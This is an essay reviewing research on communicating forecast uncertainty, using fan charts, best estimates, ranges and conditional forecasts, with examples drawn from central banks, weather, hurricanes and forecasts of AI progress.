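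Other contributors were divided. Kate Barker thought that the fans as constructed had probably outlived their usefulness. Charles Goodhart objected to using scenarios instead, because the number of possible scenarios is huge and the choice among them is even more arbitrary than a fan. David Aikman said that outsiders can hold forecasters accountable by comparing a fan with results over many years, but that it is unclear how they could do this with scenarios. Adrian Pagan wrote that in Australia, once the central bank suggests a likely path for interest rates, people start treating it as what will happen, which is close to reducing the forecast to one number. The Bank of England has meanwhile moved toward scenarios, and Reuters (2026) reported that it replaced its single forecast with three scenarios in April 2026.

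### Can the public read a fan?

Bernanke's review left open whether people who do look at a fan chart understand it. *Anchors aweigh?* (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, 2026), a Bank of England working paper, tested this on 300 people chosen to represent the British public and on 75 experts, including economics PhD students, financial journalists and central bank staff. Each participant saw five invented inflation forecasts in different formats and could earn a bonus for correct answers. The formats included a bare line, a fan with 70% and 90% bands, a pair of dotted lines marking a 99% range, a box-and-whisker plot and a speedometer-style dial.

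When asked how much uncertainty the bare line showed, half of the public correctly said they couldn't tell, and the other half thought it showed little. This is the reverse of Joslyn and Savelli's result for single temperature figures, perhaps because people have less experience of inflation forecasts being wrong.

The researchers then asked how likely inflation was to fall within a certain range. About 50% of the public answered correctly with the fan, compared with 0.2% with the bare line. A bare line contains no probabilities, so its score was bound to be close to zero, and a fairer comparison is with other formats that show a spread. The box-and-whisker plot and the speedometer both scored about 42%, and the 99% range scored 17%. About half of the public still got the answer wrong with the fan, even though the text above the chart explained both bands. Among experts, 80% got it right.

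About 80% of the public could identify the most likely value with either the line or the fan, so adding the bands did not hide the central figure. People found the fan harder to understand than the line but easier than the speedometer, rating them 4.1, 4.9 and 3.3 out of 7 respectively for ease of understanding.

The fan helped participants read probabilities when asked, but did not make them any less likely to treat the forecast as definite. Participants completed a sentence about where inflation was heading, and the correct answer used the words "most likely" instead of "definitely". About 70% chose it after seeing the bare line and 68% after seeing the fan.

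### What happens after a miss

Forecasters worry that they will lose influence if they admit uncertainty. In their second experiment, McMahon and colleagues looked at how people treat a forecast before and after it goes wrong. The abstract mentions 1,600 participants, but the data are 1,598 observations from about 799 people, who each did the exercise twice, once with a line and once with a fan chart.

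Participants saw twelve years of invented inflation figures along with the central bank's past forecasts. They predicted inflation for each of the next three years and gave a range for each prediction. Then they saw the bank's own forecast and could revise their answers. The researchers then revealed inflation for the first year, which differed from the bank's forecast by a small or large amount chosen at random. Participants revised again, saw the bank's updated forecast and made a final revision. The researchers measured how far each person's prediction for the last year was from the bank's figure.

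Before anyone saw the bank's forecast, 65% of predictions were within half a percentage point of it, and afterwards 90% were. The share fell back to 65% after the forecast turned out to be wrong, then rose to 84% after the bank updated it. People clearly used the official figure, and they relied on it less once it had been wrong.

At first, people who saw the fan ended up only about 3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) further from the bank's figure than people who saw the line. After an average miss, the two groups did not clearly differ. But when inflation had moved away from where the bank expected it to end up, people who had seen the fan stayed about 5 basis points closer to the bank's figure. When such a miss was also large and upward, they stayed about 25 basis points closer.

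The researchers compare the fan to an insurance policy, with a small disadvantage at first and a larger benefit after a bad miss. The size of the benefit is uncertain. Someone who has already seen a fan may remember it when looking at a line, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only each person's first round. The initial disadvantage was then 5 basis points and the benefit after the worst misses was 15. If a basis point matters equally before and after a miss, and only the benefit after the worst misses is counted, the fan is better overall in the full results when more than about one miss in eight is among the worst, and in the first-round results when more than one in three is. In both analyses, the fan's advantage was no longer statistically clear once the bank had published its update.

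People's ranges were far too narrow throughout. They were asked for limits that would "almost certainly" contain the true value, yet between 65% and 75% of them gave a range narrower than 1.25 percentage points, which had covered only the middle half of past inflation. The payment scheme may have encouraged this, because a narrow range earned more if the true value fell inside it. But the scheme was the same whether people saw fans or lines, so it can't explain the difference between those groups. Seeing a fan widened people's ranges by about 0.07 percentage points on average. Wide fans, which covered 90% of outcomes, added about 0.12 points, while the effect of narrow fans, which covered 70%, was too small to distinguish from zero.

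An AI forecaster who wants readers to expect a wide spread should therefore show a 90% band, or at least an 80% band, rather than a narrower one, though even this will probably change people's beliefs only a little. Wide and narrow fans protected the bank about equally after a forecast missed, which is slightly worrying. It suggests that people gave the bank credit for showing any uncertainty at all, so a forecaster could get much of the benefit from bands that are badly wrong.

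### Why the results read differently for AI

Central banks want expectations "anchored" to the official forecast because people who expect 2% inflation set wages and prices accordingly, which helps bring inflation to 2%. In the experiment by McMahon and colleagues, staying close to the official forecast was also correct, because the researchers had designed it to be the best possible forecast.

AI forecasters have no similar reason to want readers close to their best estimate. For them, the 3 basis points mean that adding the bands hardly weakened the central figure's influence on readers. This doesn't show that readers forgot the range, since the researchers asked for a single number and the centre of the fan is a sensible one to give. The result after a miss also means something different for AI forecasts. If a forecast goes badly wrong, the forecaster may have misunderstood the subject,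 in which case readers should rely on the forecast less. A fan that persuades them to keep relying on it would protect the forecaster's reputation but leave readers worse off.

An earlier laboratory experiment, reported in *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?* (Rholes and Petersen, 2020), found a larger effect on how often people copied the official figure. The 245 participants predicted inflation in a simulated economy where their predictions helped determine the outcome, some in groups of seven and others alone. They saw no official forecast, single-figure forecasts, or the same figures inside a band that would contain the true value about 66% of the time.

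The researchers counted how often people's predictions were within 5 basis points of the official figure. When people in groups saw only the figures, 41% of their predictions were that close. Adding the band reduced this to 34% for the next period and 37% for the one after. For people playing alone, the share fell from about 36% to between 23% and 24%. The band also made people in groups less sure of their own predictions. They expected to miss the next period's inflation by 30 basis points on average, up from 17 with only the figures. This was an improvement, because the researchers calculated that a rational person would have expected to miss by about 113 basis points.

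Rholes and Petersen regard the band as mostly harmful because it made group predictions slightly less accurate and increased disagreement about inflation two periods ahead. Their argument is sound for a central bank, since each player in a group does best by predicting what the others predict, and a single official number helps them coordinate. But a ministry preparing for advanced AI gains little from expecting the same date as everyone else. For an AI forecaster, a fall of about a third in the share of people who copy one figure is encouraging, and it is among the more direct evidence that adding a range reduces reliance on that figure. However, this result comes from people predicting inflation for money over 60 rounds, and many of those who moved off the official number may have picked another number nearby. Both experiments also left the central figure visible inside the band, so they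 didn't test what happens without it.

Neither experiment asked people to explain in their own words what the edges of the band meant, and people have misread such edges before. From 1993 until it introduced the fan, the Bank drew a line with a single shaded band around it. The band extended above and below the line by the average past error, so inflation should have landed inside it only a little more than half the time. According to Britton and colleagues, people often took its edges for upper and lower limits. Several shades that fade outward make this mistake less natural, but readers could still take the outermost edge for a limit.

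Joslyn and Savelli's participants made a different mistake when they took the ends of a temperature interval for the day's high and low. Readers of a fan chart about an industry as competitive as AI could easily take the top for the best company's model and the bottom for everyone else's, or the two edges for a fast and a slow scenario. No study has checked whether they do. Since plain words nearly eliminated the misreading of temperatures, a forecaster should explain the range in a sentence directly above the fan. For the invented forecast, it could be: "There is an 80% chance that the best public model's task length at the end of 2029 will be between 170 and 2,430 hours, a 10% chance that it will be shorter and a 10% chance that it will be longer."

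## Deciding whether to mark a best estimate

A forecaster who has settled on a range still has to decide whether to mark a single figure inside it. In the invented milestone forecast, the 80% interval runs from mid-2028 to the start of 2045, and the single figure would be the median, the start of 2032. It would appear as a line or a dot on a chart, or as one more date in a sentence.

The main reason to leave out a best estimate is to keep readers from anchoring on it. Journalists also can't quote a date that isn't given. A commenter on a 2021 blog post by Jessica Hullman, who studies charts of uncertainty, went further and called it dishonest to display a point estimate at all. The commenter argued that forecasters can always blame chance for missing a single figure, but have to explain any result that falls outside an interval they committed to.

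On the other hand, readers need to know where a distribution is centred as well as how wide it is, and they will probably guess if nobody tells them. Someone who sees only the two ends of the 80% interval may guess that the centre is halfway between them, in September 2036. That is too late, because there is a 75% chance that the milestone will have come by then. The invented forecast is lopsided, which readers tend not to expect. *Designing environmental uncertainty information for experts and non-experts* (Mulder, Lickiss and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier study of temperature charts in which people tended to imagine a symmetrical bell curve around the line.

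Leaving the figure out may also be futile. Another commenter under Hullman's post argued that other news outlets will publish whatever one leaves out, so people may as well get the figure from an outlet that explains its limits. Adamczewski made much the same argument about the survey of AI researchers.

Hullman's example was a compromise that *The Economist* used before the 2021 German election. Its forecast page opened with shaded ranges for the number of seats each party might win. It gave no probability of winning and no headline naming the favourite, but readers could scroll down to find the point estimates. Hullman liked the design, though the only experiment she knew of that had removed a point estimate from an interval was one she had helped to run.

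### Charts with and without a mean

Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) report that experiment in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*. They had 622 online workers play a fantasy sports game. Each chart showed two distributions of points, one for the participant's current team and one for the same team with a new player. Participants estimated how many times out of 100 the team would score more with the new player. They then decided whether to pay $1 million in game money for the player, who would improve their chance of winning an award worth $3.17 million. Paying made sense only if the team would score more with the new player more than 74 times out of 100.

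Each person saw one of four formats: 95% intervals, animated draws, density curves or plots of 20 dots. For half of the charts, the researchers added a vertical line at the mean of each distribution.

The researchers expected these lines to draw attention to the distance between the two means and away from the spread. Distance alone is a poor guide because a small gap between narrow distributions can mean that the new player nearly always helps, while a large gap between wide ones may mean much less. All the charts used the same axis, so a participant who judged by distance would underestimate the player's value most when the distributions were narrow.

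The lines had roughly the expected effect, but it was tiny. With narrow distributions, they increased the average error in people's estimates by 0.8 percentage points. With wide distributions, they reduced the error by 1.5 points for intervals and 1.0 points for density curves, but increased it by 0.3 points for animated draws.

The lines affected decisions a little more. Averaged over all four formats, participants shown narrow distributions were slightly too reluctant to pay, requiring a chance of winning about 0.6 percentage points above the best threshold, and the lines increased this error by about 1.7 points. With wide distributions, people paid too readily, accepting a chance 9.5 points below the best threshold, and the lines increased this error by about 2.1 points. For most single formats, the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and for narrow distributions drawn as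 20 dots, the lines removed a bias.

The format affected accuracy more than the line did. Without lines, people's estimates were off by an average of 8.6 points with 20 dots and 14.8 with intervals. A forecaster who replaces an interval with dots can therefore expect people's estimates to be about six points more accurate on this kind of question. Deleting only the line from an interval can be expected to change accuracy by about a point, for better or worse.

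Participants' descriptions of their method help explain why the lines had so little effect. Of the 442 people who gave a useful description, 62% relied on how far apart the distributions were and did not mention their spread. Fewer than half of that group specifically mentioned the means. The rest judged the distance by eye, which they could do with or without the lines.

Readers of AI forecasts make similar comparisons between two forecasters, or between this quarter's forecast and the last one. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder were about two years apart. That gap doesn't measure how much the two distributions overlap, and a reader who judges by distance will miss the overlap even on a chart without medians. The experiment is less informative about how people read a single forecast, because every chart in it showed two distributions.

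### Forecasting ice

Mulder and colleagues tested single forecasts in a 2020 survey that asked participants to imagine running a company that ships vegetables across an icy strait. A small ship could break through ice up to a metre thick, and a large one could handle thicker ice but cost more. The forecasts came as a worded probability, a fan, a box plot or a "spaghetti plot", which draws each run of a forecasting model as a separate line. None of the forecasts they analysed had a central line.

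The 138 participants still gave a best guess when the researchers asked for one. Academics and professional forecasters guessed 1.06 metres on average (standard deviation 0.30), while members of the public and people who use forecasts at work guessed 1.24 (standard deviation 0.42). The 18-centimetre gap matters when the choice of ship depends on whether the ice is thicker than one metre. So leaving out the central figure doesn't stop people from producing one on request, and non-experts will probably produce a different one from experts. The survey can't show whether participants would have thought of a single figure without being asked.

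Mulder, Williams and colleagues (2023) later recorded the eye movements of 65 students as they looked at the same kinds of chart, with and without a median line (*Understanding representations of uncertainty, an eye-tracking study*). With the line, students' best guesses were closer to the median. The difference was clearest when the chance of ice thicker than a metre was 30% (*t* = 11.5) and less clear when it was 50% (*t* = 3.0) or 70% (*t* = 4.7). These *t* values compare the size of the shift with the noise in the data, so they show that the shift was real but not how large it was in centimetres.

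Moving toward the median is reasonable when the question asks for a best guess, but it becomes a problem if people neglect the rest of the range. The results on whether they do are mixed. Students looked closer to the median line even when asked for the thickest ice possible, for which the median is hardly relevant. They made their other judgments faster with the line but took slightly longer to name a maximum, and the maximum they gave did not clearly change.

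Mulder and colleagues nevertheless warn that people tend to underestimate extremes when a chart has a central line. They cite the 2020 survey, but its published analysis left out the charts with lines. The eye-tracking experiment supports the weaker warning that a line draws attention away from the extremes.

In the second part of their study, Williams, Mulder and colleagues (2023) found that adding a median line to any of the three kinds of chart led students to look at fewer places, at least in the early and middle periods of viewing. The researchers interpret this as reduced mental effort and recommend a line when the forecaster wants people to use the central estimate. Their interpretation is plausible, but the students could also have examined less of the range, so a line may not help a forecaster who wants a minister to think about early arrival.

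The form of the range affected people's understanding of extremes more clearly than the line did. With box plots, students named a maximum below the top of the whisker, although the key showed a 10% chance of ice above that level. They spent 8% of their time on the key to their first box plot and 17% on the key to their first fan. They may have thought they already knew how to read a box plot.

### The line in the hurricane cone

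Hurricane maps provide the best-known case of a central line misleading people. The US National Hurricane Center draws a cone around the likely path of a storm's centre, and in 2004 the cone had a thin black line down the middle. When Hurricane Charley approached Florida that August, residents and emergency managers around Punta Gorda and Port Charlotte paid attention to the line instead of the cone, and were unprepared when the storm hit.

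*Misinterpretations of the "Cone of Uncertainty" in Florida during the 2004 Hurricane Season* (Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2007) draws on 962 public comments about the hurricane forecast map, among other material. The comments show that some people misread the map, but not how common this was, because people who send in comments are not a representative sample. Broad and colleagues do not claim that the cone directly caused anyone to stay or leave, since it was only one of the things people considered. They recommend that forecasters formally test such graphics before using them.

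The Center now publishes the cone both with and without the line, but many of the maps circulating during Hurricane Ian in 2022 still had the line, according to Skeptical Science, a climate website. If an AI forecaster offers two versions of a chart, some outlets will probably choose the one with the single date. Removing the line also doesn't help people who live just outside the cone and think they are safe.

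### Best estimates in prose

Many readers will meet an AI forecast as a sentence in an article or a briefing, with no chart. It seems natural to expect that adding a range to the sentence will make them rely less on the best estimate. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested this in 12 studies with 17,615 people, and in 11 of the 12 the range made people follow the best estimate slightly *more*. The difference was statistically clear in seven. They report the studies in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied…*

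In most of the studies, participants predicted the scores of upcoming games and then saw a statistical model's prediction. Some saw only its best estimate, such as 45 total points. Others first read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60, and then saw the same best estimate. Participants then submitted either their own prediction or the model's, and earned money for accuracy. Adding the range raised the share who chose the model's figure by about 3 percentage points. In the last study, people predicted how strangers had answered survey questions, and a range raised the share who chose an adviser's figure from 35% to 41%. Using a 95% interval instead of a 75% interval made almost no difference.

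Gaertig and Simmons then separated people whose own guess lay inside the range from those whose guess lay outside it. The table gives results from their largest sports study, a study of Covid deaths and the survey study. The figures are the percentage of choices that favoured the best estimate, except in the Covid study, where they measure how far people moved from their first guess toward the best estimate.

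| Prediction | Inside: estimate only | Inside: with range | Outside: estimate only | Outside: with range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American football scores | 24% | 27% | 56% | 61% |
| Covid deaths | 43% | 37% | 49% | 56% |
| Survey answers, 75% interval | 25% | 23% | 37% | 45% |
| Survey answers, 95% interval | 32% | 28% | 36% | 46% |

People whose own guess fell outside the range moved toward the best estimate in all these cases. For people whose guess fell inside it, the range had little effect or gave them a reason to keep their guess, except in the football study. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people use a range partly to check whether their own guess is reasonable.

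If readers of AI forecasts do the same, the range is useful to them. Someone who expects the invented milestone in 2038 can see that this is well within the forecast, while someone who expects it in 2070 learns that the forecaster thinks this is unlikely. But the second reader may then adopt 2032, because it is the only other figure given.

A range can also make bad advice more persuasive. In one baseball study, the adviser's predictions were random numbers, but adding a range to them raised the share of choices in their favour from 31% to 35%.

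These results seem to conflict with those of Rholes and Petersen, who found that a band around an official inflation forecast made people less likely to copy it. The two teams measured different things. A player in the inflation game who chose a number slightly different from the official forecast no longer counted as copying it, while most of Gaertig and Simmons's participants had to choose one of two numbers. This difference can't fully explain the conflict, because in the two Gaertig and Simmons studies that let people compromise, participants still moved slightly further toward the best estimate when they saw a range. The safest conclusion is that a forecaster can't count on a range to make people rely less on the best estimate next to it.

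### Ranges and trust

Forecasters sometimes leave out the range because they fear that including it will make them look incompetent. *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (Howe, MacInnis and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a representative sample of 1,174 American adults. Everyone read that scientists expected the sea to rise about four feet in a century. Some also read that it could rise as much as seven feet, and others that it could rise as little as one foot or as much as seven.

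Giving both the best and worst case raised the share of people with high trust in the scientists by 7.9 percentage points, according to Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm credibility* (2019). There was no such effect when only the worst case was given. This matters for AI because forecasters and executives often say something could come "as early as" a certain year and give no late date.

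Half of the participants also read that storm surges could make the damage worse in unpredictable ways. This erased the benefit and left high trust 4.9 points lower than among people who saw only the best estimate. AI forecasters face the same difficulty, because wars, new laws and unexpected discoveries could all upset a forecast. Hiding these possibilities to protect trust would be wrong. It is better to widen the interval to allow for them and state the chance that the outcome falls outside it. For example, "There is a 10% chance that it takes until after 2045" conveys a lot of uncertainty but still gives the reader something to plan with.

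Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) compared stating uncertainty in numbers with stating it in vague words. Their paper, *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, covers five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a figure for British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming since 1880. One group saw only the figure, another also saw a minimum and a maximum, and a third read that the figure was somewhat uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

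| Change compared with the figure alone, in standard deviations | Minimum and maximum | Vague words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.45 | +1.17 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.17 (not clearly different from zero) | −0.75 |
| Trust in the writers | no clear change | −0.28 |

Some loss of trust in the number is welcome if a forecaster wants readers to rely on it less. Vague words reduced that trust more than the numerical range did, but they gave readers no idea how wrong the number might be, and in this experiment they also somewhat reduced trust in the writers. The range made the number seem less certain without clearly reducing trust in the writers.

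Readers noticed that there was a range but made little use of its width. In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width, and readers found the figure about equally uncertain each time. Gaertig and Simmons's participants also followed advice equally often with narrow and wide intervals. A range is therefore not much help to a forecaster whose main message is that the range is very wide.

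The Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news* describes five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, and reports that the best results came from calling the figure an estimate and giving the range beside it. During the pandemic, however, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) found in an international experiment with 10,519 people that a numerical range around Covid statistics may slightly lower trust in the number.

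AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about their forecasts, concludes from this research in its *Paper Summary* that it is fine to state uncertainty to the public in numbers. That is a reasonable inference, but van der Bles and colleagues studied facts about the past and present, such as how many people were unemployed. Readers may react differently to a range that covers 17 years of the future.

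### Four ways to write the sentence

The evidence doesn't settle whether to include a best estimate. The effects are small and point in different directions, so the choice depends mostly on who will read the sentence and who will shorten it.

The most familiar option gives the best estimate with a range: "The median forecast for the milestone is the start of 2032, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to the start of 2045." Readers find the best estimate at once, and the wording is close to what worked best for van der Bles and colleagues. It suits analysts who need a figure for a spreadsheet. It is a poor choice for a press release, because a headline writer can drop the range and still have a complete sentence.

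Putting the range first makes a forecast harder to reduce to a single number, because someone who cuts the sentence short keeps the range. For example, a forecast could read, "There is an 80% chance that the milestone will come between mid-2028 and the start of 2045, and it is as likely to come before 2032 as later." The second half shows that the forecast is lopsided without presenting 2032 as a prediction. Gaertig and Simmons used this order in all but one of their studies, and people still followed the best estimate, so putting the range first probably doesn't reduce the estimate's influence much.

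If the forecaster gives only the range, the sentence becomes "There is an 80% chance that the milestone will come between mid-2028 and the start of 2045, a 10% chance that it will come sooner and a 10% chance that it will come later." This suits readers who must prepare for the extremes, such as a ministry writing emergency plans. Mulder and colleagues similarly advise against a central line on forecasts of maximum flood levels. But readers may take the midpoint of the range, September 2036, as the central estimate. For readers who want the median, the forecaster can put it in a table further down, as *The Economist* did with its point estimates.

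The last option gives two dates equal weight: "There is a one-in-four chance that the milestone will come by mid-2029, and a three-in-four chance that it will come by late 2036." Adamczewski recommends something similar for the survey of AI researchers. Neither date looks like the forecast, and a journalist who quotes only one will probably include its probability. A reader who takes the middle of the two dates gets early 2033, only about a year after the median. However, this format gives less information about the extremes, and a hurried reader may take 2036 for the latest possible date. It is probably the best of the four options for a general audience, although nobody seems to have tested them against one another with an AI forecast.

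## Stating forecasts that depend on a condition

Some ranges are wide because they combine very different futures. A milestone may come years later if governments slow AI development, and a single distribution has to cover both that case and the case where they don't. A forecaster can separate these cases by publishing conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that apply only if a stated event or policy occurs, such as a deliberate slowdown, a shortage of computing power or a new law. Each condition needs at least two forecasts, one for if it occurs and one for if it doesn't.

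### Joining the branches

In a third invented forecast, there is a 30% chance of a deliberate slowdown. The milestone has a 60% chance of coming by the start of 2030 without a slowdown, and a 20% chance with one. To get the overall chance, the forecaster multiplies the figure in each branch by the probability of that branch and adds the results:

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 42% + 6% = 48%

Anyone who quotes the 60% without its condition overstates the forecast by 12 percentage points. This makes the milestone seem likely to be reached by the date, although the forecaster thinks it is slightly more likely not to be.

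Readers who disagree about the chance of a slowdown can substitute their own estimate, which they couldn't do from the overall 48% alone. The overall figure becomes 56% if they put the chance of a slowdown at 10%, and 40% if they put it at 50%.

Readers can also use the rule to find mistakes. The overall chance must lie between the two conditional ones, here 20% and 60%. Suppose a forecaster publishes 48% overall, 60% without a slowdown and a 10% chance of a slowdown. The case without a slowdown alone would contribute 54% (90% × 60%), which is more than the total, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

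A forecaster who publishes a median for each branch should calculate the overall median from the full distributions, because a weighted average of the branch medians can give the wrong date. Suppose the wait in each branch of the invented forecast is lognormal with a log standard deviation of 1. The median is then May 2029 without a slowdown and December 2033 with one. Weighting those dates by 70% and 30% gives September 2030, but the overall median is March 2030.

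### Dates that assume no slowdown

The AI Futures Project attached no conditions to the median dates it forecast in the first quarter of 2026, but in August it began assuming that work goes as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they thought this was more informative than trying to account for how likely various levels of slowdown were.

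*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". It defines this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

The August condition is stricter than the November one. A law that delayed each new model by a few weeks would violate the August condition but probably not the November one. Someone who compares the year's dates is therefore comparing conditions as well as opinions. In the invented forecast, switching from the overall figure to the one that assumes no slowdown would raise the published chance from 48% to 60%, even without any news.

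A reader who wants an overall forecast from the November update has to estimate the chance of a slowdown. Suppose "likely" means a 60% chance if there is no slowdown, and the reader thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance and would rule out a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. The overall chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is then 42%, which makes it less likely than not.

Lifland and colleagues also call for a pause in frontier AI development. This is consistent with their forecast, because their date describes what they expect if nobody acts on that advice. But it makes the wording of the condition important, because if 2027 passes without the milestone, supporters could point to some new rule and say that the condition failed. A forecaster can prevent this argument by defining a substantial slowdown in advance, for example as a legal limit that keeps training runs below a stated size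 for at least six months.

### Choosing the conditions

What readers need from a conditional forecast depends on whether they control the condition. The US government could order a slowdown in AI development, so it needs forecasts with and without one to compare, and has little use for an outsider's estimate of what it will decide. A ministry in a small country can't order a slowdown, so it also needs to know how likely one is. A forecaster writing for both should publish the probability of the condition alongside the two forecasts.

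Some forecasts depend on conditions that nobody chooses, such as the result of an evaluation. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of accuracy. The participants predicted how much AI progress would accelerate, and how that would affect society, if evaluations of AI systems produced various hypothetical results. A government can use these forecasts to work out in advance what it should conclude from a result.

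Conditional forecasts made in advance can still fail when something unexpected happens. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated from a METR report on Anthropic that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. This had been very unlikely in their simulation. Even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive, had put the chance below 4% less than three months earlier. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched the estimate, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The forecasters also looked for faults in the simulation instead of simply adopting the February date, which was sensible because a surprising result is evidence against the model as well as about the future.

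Each yes-or-no condition doubles the number of branches. A slowdown, a compute shortage and a new law can each happen or not, which makes eight combinations, and few readers will compare eight probabilities. Two or three branches are usually enough if the forecaster picks the condition that matters most.

One way to choose a condition is by how far the forecast would move, on average, once people knew whether the condition had occurred. In the invented forecast, the 48% falls by 28 points if there is a slowdown and rises by 12 if there isn't, an average move of 16.8 points. A war with a 2% chance of happening might cut the figure to 5%, but the average move is only 1.7 points because the war is so unlikely. By this measure, the slowdown is worth a separate branch but the war isn't.

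*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar idea to find useful questions about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters. Each gave a probability of extinction, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change that probability. Later events could depend on earlier ones, forming a tree. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions, such as whether AI systems will, by 2030, stop at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their forecasts of extinction.

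Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms (*p* = 0.025). But that result depends on eight people's predictions of how they would change their own minds. The best question also scored only about 6% of the maximum possible, so no single event would have settled much. The method is also expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews that each produce one or two questions.

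Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) describes a simpler format used on its public forecasting site. Forecasters answer the same question twice, once assuming that an event happens and once assuming that it doesn't, and the site shows both answers. Readers should be less likely to lose track of the condition, because neither figure makes much sense without the other.

However, only one forecast in each pair can be scored. If each condition has a 10% chance of occurring, a forecaster needs about a thousand pairs to collect a hundred results from the branches where the condition occurs. Coverage is therefore hardest to check for the unlikely branches, which may matter most to a government.

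### Uncertainty inside each branch

A forecast that states its condition can still be reduced to a single number. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked 69 economists, along with other groups, to predict the US economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The economists also gave the probability of each scenario and an overall forecast.

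| AI progress by 2030 | Average probability | Median forecast of yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% |
| Overall forecast | | 2.5% |

The joining rule gives 2.47%, almost exactly the overall forecast. The match is slightly lucky, because the rule holds for averages and these figures are medians.

A forecast that depends on a condition needs a separate range for each scenario. Reporting only that economists expect 3.3% growth if AI progress is rapid would be accurate, but it would omit how uncertain they are. The typical 80% interval in the rapid scenario ran from 1.2% to 5.5%, wider than the overall interval of 1.0% to 4.0%. Karger and colleagues calculated that differences between the rapid scenario and the other two combined accounted for only about 5% of the variance in the economists' growth forecasts,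 so learning whether progress had been rapid would leave most of the uncertainty in place.

Experts often give conditional forecasts that are inconsistent with their overall forecast. The researchers flagged any overall forecast that lay outside the person's three conditional ones, invited the experts to revise it and excluded the answers that still failed. They also compared each overall forecast with the one implied by the joining rule, but they allowed a gap of up to five times the forecast, so this check could catch little besides typing errors. When they later fitted curves to the economists' ranges, between 11% and 21% of the results, depending on the question, were incoherent because the overall range was too narrow to contain the rapid scenario at the probability the economist had given it. The curves may have caused some of this incoherence, but anyone publishing several conditional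 forecasts should first check that they are consistent.

### Seeing a policy and causing one

The chance that an AI milestone arrives by 2030 can differ depending on whether the condition is "if we see a slowdown" or "if we cause a slowdown". Governments may be more likely to intervene when AI is advancing quickly. If so, the milestone will often already be close when a slowdown occurs, and its chance of arriving by 2030 will be higher than if a government slowed development regardless of the circumstances. An investor watching the news needs the forecast for seeing a slowdown, and a minister choosing a policy needs the forecast for causing one.

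Karger and colleagues asked about six policies in the way a minister needs. Participants had to judge each policy without considering the circumstances in which a government might adopt it, even though many thought that rapid AI progress would make such policies more likely. Economists' median forecast was that a universal basic income of $1,000 a month, funded by a 15% value-added tax (VAT), would have no effect on GDP growth.

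These two beliefs are enough to produce a misleading forecast. Suppose the chance of a basic income is 40% if AI progress is rapid and 5% otherwise (both figures are invented). Combined with the economists' scenario probabilities and growth forecasts, these figures give expected growth of about 2.9% in futures with a basic income and 2.4% in futures without one. The half-point gap arises because a basic income is more likely in futures where AI has already raised growth. A reader could mistake the gap for a benefit of the policy, which has no effect on growth in this calculation.

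Metaculus also warns users that it is difficult to tell where the causality comes from in conditional comparisons. Such warnings are easy to miss. The abstract of the economic study attributes roughly 10 million lost jobs by 2050 to AI in the rapid scenario, a figure calculated by comparing that scenario with the slow one. The caution that this difference is not a cleanly identified causal effect is in a footnote.

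### Whether the condition survives

The title of the November update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", includes no condition. In the opening summary, Lifland and colleagues put the forecast for 2027 in bold type, but not the words about a slowdown that immediately follow it.

Two days later, a Chinese news site ran the story under a headline that a super AI researcher might come next year, and gave the condition only in the body of the article (凤凰网, *前OpenAI研究员改口*, 2026). *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), which criticizes the forecast, first reports the forecast's 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI by the end of 2027, then sums it up as "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027." This summary omits the range and the condition, and at the low end of the range the forecasters think the milestone will probably not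 come by then.

Tadepalli's objection shows why splitting a forecast helps. He argues that the METR report is evidence about how soon AI will automate AI research, but not about whether such AI will then become superhuman at everything else. Suppose one forecaster gives the first step a 70% chance of happening by 2028 and the second a 60% chance of following in time, for 42% overall. If new evidence raises the first figure to 90%, the total rises to 54%. For another forecaster who gives the second step only a 20% chance, the same evidence raises the total from 14% to 18%. Stating the steps separately lets both forecasters see that they disagree about the second one.

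These examples show that people drop conditions, but not how often. The studies of conditional forecasts cited here tested forecasters and their questions. None tested whether readers remember the condition or rely less on a single figure because of it, so the claim that conditions help readers is based on argument rather than experiment.

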